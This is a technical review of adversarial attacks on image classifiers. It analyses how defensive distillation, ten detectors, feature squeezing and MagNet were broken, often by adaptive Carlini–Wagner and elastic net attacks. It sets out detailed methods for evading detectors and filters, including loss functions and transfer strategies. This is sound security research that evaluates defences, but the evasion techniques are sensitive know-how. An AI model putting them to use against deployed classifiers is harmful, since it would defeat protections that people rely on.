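The idea was that probabilities carry more information than labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", whereas its ordinary label trains the network towards full confidence in "7". Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues expected the softer targets to make the network's output change more gradually around each image. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. The temperature returns to 1 after training, but their intuition was that the lower sensitivity would stay in the weights.

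They tested the defence with the saliency-map attack JSMA, targeting all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images and changing at most 112 values per image. At temperature T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while the network's accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) also tested the defence with the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, its success rate fell from 88% to under 1.5%.

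Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues also argued that the defence would not start an arms race. They wrote that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal for any network, and that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the distillation.

### Saturated probabilities

The flaw comes from resetting T to 1 after training. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to produce confident probabilities. The logits stay large when T returns to 1. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

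Suppose the logits 5, 3 and 1 become 500, 300 and 100. At T = 100 the probabilities are the same as before, but at T = 1 the second class gets about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the third about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the three probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0.

If the first class is correct, the stored probabilities match the label exactly, and the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to every logit is 0. An untargeted fast gradient sign attack then takes the sign of 0 and leaves every pixel unchanged.

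A targeted attack should work better, because the exact derivative on the target's logit is close to −1. But code that computes the probability and then takes its logarithm has to multiply the slope of the probability, which has rounded to 0, by the reciprocal of the probability, which is infinite. Safeguards against taking the logarithm of 0 can turn the result into 0. This is probably why Carlini and Wagner found that the targeted L-BFGS attack made no progress and stopped. The attack worked again when they replaced the cross-entropy with their own loss, and they note that dividing the logits by T would also fix it.

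The original experiments already showed signs of saturation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues found a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother network, but they were computing in 32-bit arithmetic, and most of those gradients were probably zero. Their confidence figures also suggest saturation. At T = 20, the network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, and its confidence, counted as 0 for every mistake, averaged 81.06%, so it was on average more than 99% confident when it was right.

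*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues, calls defences of this kind gradient masking. They make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

The Carlini–Wagner and elastic net attacks avoid the problem because their margin loss is computed directly from the logits, without the softmax. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the loss and its gradient by 100, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty constant c by 100. The search for c adjusts for this automatically. In the two-pixel example, the smallest c that works drops from 0.2 to 0.002, and the smallest change is still (0.3, 0.1).

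### Two failures that saturation does not explain

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested defensive distillation with JSMA-F, which uses the network's output probabilities and fails because they saturate. JSMA-Z uses logits instead, but Carlini and Wagner found that it also failed.

Carlini and Wagner attribute JSMA-Z's failure on distilled networks to the equal weight it gives every class other than the target. They think distillation magnifies this weakness by making all the logits larger.

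That cannot be the whole explanation. JSMA-Z picks the pair of pixels with the largest −αβ, where α and β are sums of logit slopes. If every logit grows by the same factor T, every −αβ grows by T², so JSMA-Z still picks the same pair. For JSMA-Z to fail, distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another.

Dividing the logits by T restores the gradients that the fast gradient sign method uses. Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still resisted this attack, and say they cannot explain why. They cite a report by Papernot and McDaniel for this result, but it does not mention dividing the logits. If distillation only multiplied an ordinary network's logits by T, the division would undo the defence. Apparently distillation also changes the network in some other way, enough to stop an attack that takes a single large step.

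### The first break

Carlini and Wagner published the first of these, a small repair to JSMA, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* in July 2016. They divided the logits by T, applied the softmax, and used the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two.

Dividing by T was probably the main reason the attack succeeded. When α and β are computed from probabilities, β equals −α, so the product and the difference rank pixels in the same order whenever some pixel raises the target's probability. Working with single pixels mainly made the attack faster, by a factor of several hundred.

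On MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, which Carlini and Wagner give as 4.7% of the image. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, undoing one multiplication was enough to defeat a defence that had been credited with stopping more than 99% of attacks.

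### All three Carlini–Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner distilled networks at T = 100, using the same architectures as their undefended networks. The L0, L2 and L∞ attacks reached every target on the distilled networks without modification. The table gives the mean distance for the undefended network, then for the distilled one.

| Undefended → distilled | L0 attack (pixels) | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
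|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 → 10 | 1.36 → 1.7 | 0.13 → 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 16 → 19 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 → 36 | 2.60 → 2.9 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 → 7.4 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.0092 → 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 → 15 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.013 → 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 → 29 | 0.51 → 0.92 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

The figure of 0.002 is almost certainly a misprint. It is about half a grey level, smaller than any change an 8-bit image allows. Even if the network already misclassified a fifth of the images, which would then need no change, the mean could not be that low.

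Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That fits MNIST, where the distances grew by 8 to 25%, but it understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 distances roughly doubled. Those distances were very small to begin with, though. A distance of 0.60 is a root-mean-square change of less than three grey levels, and the 0.36 for the easiest targets is still less than half of what DeepFool needed on the undefended network.

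An attack that uses no gradients gives similar results. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the network outputs. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. Saturation doesn't affect it, because scaling up the logits doesn't change which one is largest. They trained their distilled networks with Carlini and Wagner's code. They report median squared distances between the original and adversarial images. After taking square roots, the distances were about 8% larger with distillation on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

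### The effect of temperature

In the original tests, a higher temperature gave a stronger defence. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on MNIST with temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate again fell sharply, but the mean distance found by their L2 attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature.

Chen and colleagues ran the L2 attack and the elastic net attack at eleven temperatures on both datasets. For random targets, both succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. The table lists some of their mean distances alongside the original success rates for JSMA. The elastic net results use the L1 rule.

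| T | JSMA success, MNIST / CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L2 distance, MNIST / CIFAR-10 | Elastic net L1 distance, MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% / 93% | 1.94 / 0.36 | 14.0 / 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.8% / 48% | 2.18 / 0.45 | 16.2 / 6.9 |
| 20 | 1.3% / 18% | 2.11 / 0.53 | 16.2 / 8.9 |
| 50 | 1.5% / 6.2% | 2.11 / 0.56 | 17.0 / 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.5% / 5.1% | 2.30 / 0.61 | 18.4 / 9.8 |

On MNIST, the L2 distance fluctuates with little trend as the temperature T changes, in line with Carlini and Wagner's result. On CIFAR-10, it rises by about 70% between T = 1 and T = 100, so temperature has some effect there, but far less than JSMA's success rates suggested.

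The elastic net attack still makes smaller changes in L1 distance than the Carlini–Wagner attack on distilled networks. At T = 100 on CIFAR-10, the mean L1 distance is 9.8 for the elastic net attack and 21.5 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The elastic net attack's success rate is little evidence of the L1 penalty's effect, since both attacks get past the defence through the same margin loss.

### Transferring examples from an undefended network

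Adversarial examples made on one network often fool another. Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence has to prevent this, because otherwise an attacker can train an undefended network, make adversarial examples on it, and use them against the defended network without needing its gradients.

Katzir and Elovici explain why distillation offers little protection here. It removes the gradient around images that the network classifies correctly, but it makes the network more certain of the wrong label on images it would have misclassified.

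When the confidence parameter κ is 0, an adversarial example lies right at the first network's decision boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. Raising κ pushes the example further into the target class. To test whether this helps examples transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the share reached 100% at κ = 40.

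Chen and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST with both attacks. The table gives the share of examples that the distilled network classified as the target label. The elastic net attack used the elastic net rule. The last column gives the mean L2 length of the successful changes for random targets.

| κ | Random target: Carlini–Wagner / elastic net | Hardest target: Carlini–Wagner / elastic net | L2 length, random target |
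|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% | 1.03 / 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% / 8.4% | 0% / 0% | 2.00 / 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% / 37.0% | 2.4% / 1.8% | 3.32 / 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% / 76.3% | 23.0% / 23.7% | 4.15 / 3.91 |
| 35 | 84.2% / 87.9% | 30.5% / 47.4% | 4.58 / 4.32 |
| 40 | 87.4% / 95.2% | 21.0% / 71.3% | 4.98 / 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% / 98.6% | 0.5% / 87.0% | 5.64 / 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% / 90.0% | 0% / 13.3% | 6.40 / 6.42 |

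The elastic net attack's transfer rate peaks at nearly 99%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's at about 87%. For the hardest targets, the peaks are 87% for the elastic net attack and 30.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Iterated gradient methods, which have no confidence parameter κ, transferred less than 2% of the time for random targets.

Chen and colleagues conclude that L1-based examples transfer better. They attribute this to the shrinkage-thresholding step, which they call a "robust version" of the Carlini–Wagner attack. But if thresholding made examples more transferable, the advantage should appear at every κ. Up to κ = 30 the two attacks perform about equally, and at κ = 20 the Carlini–Wagner attack is ahead. L1-based examples have a clear advantage only at high κ, where the Carlini–Wagner attack starts to do worse as κ rises.

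Chen and colleagues suggest that success falls at very high κ because the optimiser may fail to find an image with the required lead. The Carlini–Wagner attack could easily run into this problem at a lower κ than the elastic net attack. In their tests it had only 1,000 steps per run, and its tanh change of variables makes black pixels slow to change. A black pixel needs about 870 full-size steps to reach a grey level of 0.9. At κ = 40, the largest change in a successful example averaged 0.92, so a 1,000-step run would have had few steps to spare. The elastic net attack avoids this slow start because it works on the pixels directly.

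The distances support this explanation. For the easiest targets at κ = 60, where both attacks always transferred, the Carlini–Wagner changes had a mean L2 length of 4.70 and the elastic net changes 4.56. An attack that minimises only L2 should not produce a larger L2 distance than one that also penalises L1, unless its solver has failed to reach the minimum. The shortage of steps may also explain why Chen and colleagues got 87% at κ = 40, where Carlini and Wagner had reported 100%. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for 10,000 steps at κ = 50 would be a simple check.

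Such large changes may also no longer count as slight. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, inspected altered MNIST digits and found that changes longer than about 5 in L2 begin to alter the digit itself, either erasing part of it or letting the target digit show through. At their peaks for the hardest targets, the two attacks made changes with mean lengths of 8.1 and 8.9. Some of those images may no longer show the original digit, so the contrast between 87% and 30.5% is weak evidence about adversarial examples.

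These transfer results all come from one small dataset and one pair of networks. They show that distillation does not stop transfer, but they do not establish that an L1 penalty improves it.

### Attempts to keep the idea alive

By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation by transfer and by optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking. They proposed a variant that keeps T = 1 throughout. It runs the first network repeatedly with random units switched off, measures how much the logits vary, and trains the second network to assign uncertain images partly to an extra "outlier" class.

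Papernot and McDaniel's variant of defensive distillation reduced accuracy on MNIST from 98.41% to 97.28%. Adversarial examples made on a separate network fooled the defended network about as often as examples made on it directly, which suggests that the variant does not depend on masked gradients. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still succeed against it with κ between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary.

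The saturation effect also appears in networks trained without a teacher. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ordinary classifiers at temperatures up to 100 and tested them at 1. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy, changing each pixel by up to 8/255. Under this attack, the network trained at T = 1 had 0% accuracy and the one trained at T = 100 had 94%. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same budget, the T = 100 network had only 37% accuracy.

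Xuan and colleagues present the 94% as robustness, arguing that running the attack at T = 1 keeps its gradients from shrinking. But returning to T = 1 saturates a network trained at T = 100. Repeating the 20-step attack with the logits divided by 100 would show how much of the 94% is real robustness. Even the 37% is probably too high, because the network trained at T = 1 still classified 19% of images correctly under the same Carlini–Wagner attack, but none under the cross-entropy attack.

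## Detectors and input filters tested with both attacks

Defensive distillation retrains the network, but most other defences of 2017 left the classifier unchanged and worked on the image. A detector rejects images that look adversarial, while an input filter alters every image before classification to try to remove an attacker's changes. Both appear most effective against a Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0. That attack returns an image only just past the decision boundary, where a slight blur often restores the correct label.

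### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered three attackers, who differ in what they know:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, and attacks the bare classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and attacks the classifier and the detector together.
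- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or its exact training data. This attacker trains a copy, attacks the copy, and relies on the examples transferring.

A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks also fails against better-informed attackers, because they can use the same examples. The limited-knowledge test is therefore useful only for a detector that stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one.

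The ten detectors work in four ways:

- Three train a classifier to recognise adversarial examples. It can be an extra class in the original network, a separate network that looks at the image, or a separate network that reads the original network's inner layers.
- Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the training images each explains. One checks for unusual weights on the last patterns, one discards all but the first few patterns before classifying, and one applies PCA to the inner layers.
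- Two are statistical tests. Maximum mean discrepancy asks whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. Kernel density estimation measures how close an image's values in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label.
- Two check whether the label is stable. The dropout detector runs the network about 30 times with random units switched off and rejects images whose predictions vary too much. The blur defence averages each pixel with its neighbours before classifying.

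### Failures against the unmodified attack

Several detectors failed even the zero-knowledge test. The detector that uses the outputs of the network's inner layers had caught 99% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples made with the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, and it also rejected 28% of natural images.

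A detector using PCA on the network's inner layers had caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false alarms. Against the L2 attack on MNIST, its first stage caught 62% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 37% of natural images. The full detector rejects an image if any stage does, so it rejected 92% of natural images. The maximum mean discrepancy test could not distinguish a batch of 100 adversarial images from natural ones on MNIST, or even a batch of 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

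Other detectors worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. PCA on the pixels separated adversarial digits from natural ones, but Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always black, and the last principal components consist mostly of those pixels. The detector picks up the slight changes that the attack makes to them. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset. Kernel density estimation also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical of their new label than the original images did of the correct one.

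### Adding the detector to the attack's loss

To attack a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function G with one extra class, "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i
G(x) for the extra class = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)ᵢ

D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 3 and 1. If D is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and wins. If D is −0.2, it scores 4 and the first class wins. The attacker runs the ordinary L2 attack on G with an ordinary class as the target, and any image that succeeds fools the classifier and passes the detector. The construction assumes that the classifier's largest logit is positive, because a negative one would reverse the effect.

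For kernel density estimation, they added a separate term to the loss instead:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ( f(x+δ) + max(−log K(x+δ) − ε, 0) )

K is the density score, which is low for unusual images. They set ε to the median of −log K on the training images, so the new term disappears once the altered image looks more typical than half of them. They ran the search in two phases, which lets each phase use its own c. The first finds an ordinary adversarial example, and the second changes that example until the detector accepts it.

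The attack's success depends heavily on the form of the loss. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector using G, it still caught 60% of the examples. They attribute this to the detector measuring variation in the probabilities rather than the logits, so that no single value of c works well, as with the probability-based losses in their original comparison. They then fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, computed the margin loss f for each resulting network, and minimised the total. An image that all these networks assign to the target class will probably get the same label under new random choices. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

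The table shows how each detector did against the unmodified attack and how much larger the changes to the input had to be once the attack took the detector into account. Distances are mean L2, with the value for the undefended network given first.

| Detector | Against the unmodified attack | Distance with an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: caught 98.5%. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false alarms | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.26. CIFAR-10: under 5% more |
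| Separate network, reads pixels | MNIST: caught 98%. CIFAR-10: as above | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.31. CIFAR-10: under 5% more |
| Separate network, reads inner layers | CIFAR-10: caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 |
| PCA on pixels | Worked on MNIST only | Evaded by leaving the last patterns unchanged |
| First PCA patterns only | – | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
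| PCA on inner layers | Failed on both | – |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Failed on both | – |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST only | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68. CIFAR-10: about 5 times, to 1.1 |
| Blur | Corrected 80% of examples with κ = 0 | No increase |

The blur result shows most clearly that testing with a default attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. An attacker who ignored the blur needed changes three times as large to get past it reliably. But averaging neighbouring pixels is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer, so an attacker can treat the blur as part of the network and compute gradients through it as usual. The attacker then needs no larger changes than on the undefended network.

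Keeping only the first 25 of the 784 principal components made a fully connected network nearly three times as robust, but that network was much weaker than a convolutional one to begin with. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same idea to a convolutional network, its robustness did not improve.

Dropout was the strongest defence. Carlini and Wagner say that evading it on MNIST required the largest distance of any defence, 3.68, although their figure for kernel density on MNIST is 3.81. Dropout was clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, but the distance of 1.1 there is a root-mean-square change of about five grey levels, which they describe as imperceptible.

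The limited-knowledge attacks also worked. With the extra-class detector on MNIST, 98% of the examples transferred from the attacker's copy to the defender's network, at a mean distance of 5.3. Transfer between two undefended networks already required 5.1, so the detector barely increased the distance needed. But Papernot and McDaniel observed that changes of that size begin to alter the digit itself, so these figures are better evidence about the detector than about how well an attacker could hide. Against kernel density detection, an attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, did as well as one with full knowledge.

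Combining detectors did not help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined the kernel density detector and the two separate-network detectors on CIFAR-10, rejecting an image if any of the three did. They attacked the combination using the same function G, with D set to the highest of the three detector scores. The distance rose from 0.11 to 0.18. One reason may be that examples made to evade one detector often evade another. Of those made against the inner-layer detector, 92% also passed the kernel density test and 51% passed the network that takes pixels as input. However, only about a fifth of the examples made against kernel density passed either network.

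### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the network's prediction for an image with its prediction for a simplified copy, and rejects the image if the two differ a lot. Xu and colleagues simplified images in two ways. Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel to fewer levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. A 1-bit filter, for example, turns every pixel black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which erases large changes to a few isolated pixels. A 2×2 median filter does this by replacing each pixel with the median of a small block.

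The detector's score is the L1 distance between the two lists of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the network is certain of two different labels. With several filters, the detector takes the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only natural images, so that the detector would reject no more than 5% of them.

An early test made a single filter look very strong. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the three Carlini–Wagner attacks with the default settings of Carlini's code, where κ is 0, except that they cut the L2 attack to 1,000 steps. A 2×2 median filter reduced the share of images that reached the target label from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A detector based on the same filter correctly classified 98.8% of MNIST images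 and 87.5% of CIFAR-10 images as natural or adversarial. It also rejected a fifth of the natural CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this to a weak classifier, which got only 78.3% of the natural images right. They acknowledge that the filter works so well partly because these attacks change the image so little.

In a later, fuller study, Xu and colleagues raised the confidence of the adversarial examples, combined the filters into one detector per dataset, and also tried older attacks. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector caught, based on about 50 images per attack. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks targeting the next class and the second is for attacks targeting the least likely class.

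| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 91.5% / 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 100% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% | 97.9% / 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 91.1% / 93.8% | 98.1% / 100% | 98.2% / 100% |
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

On the colour datasets, the detector did far worse against the two simplest attacks than against the best ones. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the simple attacks make larger changes, which the filters cannot undo. If so, a Carlini–Wagner attack that made larger changes should also evade the detector.

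### Raising κ against feature squeezing

Sharma and Chen (2018) tried this in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They report that the feature squeezing experiments had used κ = 10. They started at that value and raised it, without otherwise adapting either attack to the detector. They used 100 images per dataset and the networks, filters and thresholds of Xu and colleagues. Each cell gives the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, then that of the elastic net attack. The last column gives mean L2 lengths for untargeted attacks.

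| Dataset and κ | Any wrong label | Next class | Least likely class | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0% / 24% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 7% | 1.96 / 2.29 |
| MNIST, 20 | 15% / 80% | 10% / 65% | 24% / 78% | 2.47 / 2.77 |
| MNIST, 30 | 64% / 95% | 67% / 97% | 91% / 93% | 3.02 / 3.26 |
| MNIST, 40 | 87% / 97% | 97% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3.59 / 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 32% / 46% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 0.27 / 0.38 |
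| CIFAR-10, 30 | 78% / 78% | 51% / 51% | 6% / 23% | 0.71 / 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 96% / 94% | 98% / 96% | 94% / 90% | 1.42 / 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2.83 / 2.67 |

The choice of κ matters much more than the choice of attack. At κ = 10, the detector stops every targeted Carlini–Wagner example. By κ = 40 on MNIST and κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, it stops very few.

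The elastic net attack has a clear advantage only on MNIST at low κ. Sharma and Chen write that it does better "in all cases", but their CIFAR-10 figures include several ties, and at κ = 50 the Carlini–Wagner attack is slightly ahead in every column. The 1-bit filter probably explains much of the advantage on MNIST. A change to a black pixel survives that filter only if it raises the pixel past 0.5, and the elastic net attack concentrates its change in pixels that it raises that far. At κ = 10, the largest change to a pixel averages 0.88 for the untargeted elastic net attack and 0.57 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The CIFAR-10 detector keeps 32 levels per colour, so much smaller changes can survive.

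How slight these changes are depends on the dataset. At κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner changes have a root-mean-square size of about 6.5 grey levels. On MNIST, the largest change to a pixel averages more than half the range from black to white at every setting in the table. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal from randomly selected examples, without testing it on human viewers.

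### An adaptive attack on feature squeezing, and the reply

Warren He and colleagues had already broken an earlier version of the detector by adapting the L2 attack to it. They ran the optimiser on two copies of the network at once, one of which received the smoothed image, and used the gradients of both. The colour-depth filter rounds pixel values, which gives no useful gradient, so they left it out of the search. They checked every intermediate image against the full detector, restarted from random points, and kept the passing image closest to the original.

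The attack succeeded on every image. The mean distance rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues call the MNIST changes very small, but 4.76 is close to the distance at which digits start to change. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the search was far from optimal. The attack needed a distance of 0.945 to evade the colour-depth filter alone but only 0.601 to evade the complete detector, although an image that evades the complete detector will normally fool that filter too.

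Xu and colleagues replied by running the adaptive attack on their own MNIST network, with a stricter threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack's success rate fell to 68% when any wrong label counted, 44% when the target was the next class and 24% when it was the least likely class. They also objected that the attack could change pixels by any amount and that many of the resulting digits looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeded 1% of the time and the targeted attacks never did.

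The objection about unrecognisable digits is fair, but the 0.3 limit favours the 1-bit filter. Under that limit, no pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 can cross the filter's cutoff, and most MNIST pixels are black or white. The results are therefore weak evidence about colour photographs, on which Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack. They also describe clipping the changes to the limit. If they clipped only after the attack had finished, an attack that searched within the limit from the start might do better.

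Their other countermeasure was to randomise the 1-bit filter's cutoff so that an attacker could not know it in advance. Attack success rates fell to 17%, 16% and 8%. Attacking three cutoffs at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) raised them again to 47%, 35% and 29%, but with larger changes, whose mean L2 lengths were 5.5 and 5.8 for the targeted attacks. On MNIST, the defence therefore forces an informed attacker to make large changes, but this is a much weaker claim than detecting nearly all Carlini–Wagner examples.

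### MagNet

MagNet combines a detector with an input filter. Both rely on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a restricted internal representation. Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, trained them only on natural images, so they should copy natural images well and unusual ones badly.

MagNet's detector, which is meant to catch large changes, rejects an image if an autoencoder's copy of it differs too much from the original. On CIFAR-10, it also rejects an image if the classifier's probabilities for the image and the copy diverge too much. The softmax temperatures for this test are 10 and 40, so that the probabilities do not saturate. If an image passes, MagNet's second part, the reformer, gives the classifier an autoencoder's copy instead of the original, which is meant to remove small changes.

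Meng counted a defence as successful if it rejected an adversarial example or classified it correctly. Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not MagNet, MagNet stopped 99.5% of Carlini–Wagner L2 examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. The L0 attack did best, but MagNet stopped 92.0% of its examples on MNIST and 77.5% on CIFAR-10. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

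Meng varied κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, whereas the first squeezing test relied on κ = 0. At every value, MagNet stopped more than 99% of the examples on MNIST and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it was weakest in the middle of the range, where the changes were too large for the reformer to correct but too small for the detector to catch.

Meng conceded that MagNet fails against an attacker who knows its parameters. When the L2 attack targeted the reformer, every example fooled MagNet. Meng proposed training several different autoencoders and picking one at random for each use, so that even an attacker who knew the design could not tell which one to attack. In a test with eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, examples made against one autoencoder almost always worked when the defender used that same one. When the defender used a different autoencoder, the classifier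 was right more than 90% of the time. With a random choice, it was right about 81% of the time, roughly what one would expect if the attack works only when the attacker guesses the autoencoder correctly.

That test used κ = 0 and attacked a single autoencoder at a time. Meng chose the low κ because the test left out MagNet's detectors, the part that catches high-confidence examples.

### Breaking MagNet by transfer

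Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked many autoencoders at once. They trained 32 of their own, different from the 16 that the defender would use, and solved:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · Σⱼ f(Rⱼ(x+δ)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x+δ) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ(x+δ) is reformer j's copy of the altered image, and f is the margin loss with κ = 1. Dⱼ is detector j's score and τⱼ is its threshold, so the last term is zero once every detector accepts the image. The attack searches for c and d together. Carlini and Wagner set stricter thresholds, which rejected 1% of natural images instead of 0.1%, to allow for differences between their detectors and the defender's.

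The examples reached a randomly chosen target label on the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The mean distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Setting κ = 1 was enough, whereas transfer to a distilled network had required κ = 40. The attacker's autoencoders closely resembled the defender's, and an image that fools 32 such autoencoders will usually fool another one like them.

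The same paper covers two other defences, which Carlini and Wagner attacked without a new loss. One trained the network on noisy images and capped the output of its units. This increased the distance between the adversarial examples and the originals by about 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. The other, APE-GAN, resembles MagNet's reformer but trains its filter against a second network, which is trained to distinguish filtered images from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner treated the filter as part of the classifier and succeeded every time. On average, the filter magnified the attacker's changes, leaving the images further from the originals than the adversarial examples were.

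### The elastic net attack on MagNet

Carlini and Wagner needed to know that MagNet was in use to break it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, asked whether an attacker could succeed without knowing this. They used the Carlini–Wagner and elastic net attacks to make untargeted examples on the undefended classifier, with 1,000 images per dataset, then tested them on the same classifier protected by MagNet.

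At its best κ, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack got past MagNet 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The elastic net attack reached 90% and 80%. Raising κ further did not help the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, because the detector catches larger changes more easily. In contrast, both attacks got past feature squeezing once κ was high enough.

Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original's performance. On CIFAR-10, their version let through 52% of Carlini–Wagner examples at the worst κ, while Meng's had let through less than 20%. Some of the elastic net attack's success may therefore be due to a weaker copy of the defence. Xu and colleagues tested MagNet's detectors without the reformer and found that they caught 95.6% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST but only 50.5% on CIFAR-10.

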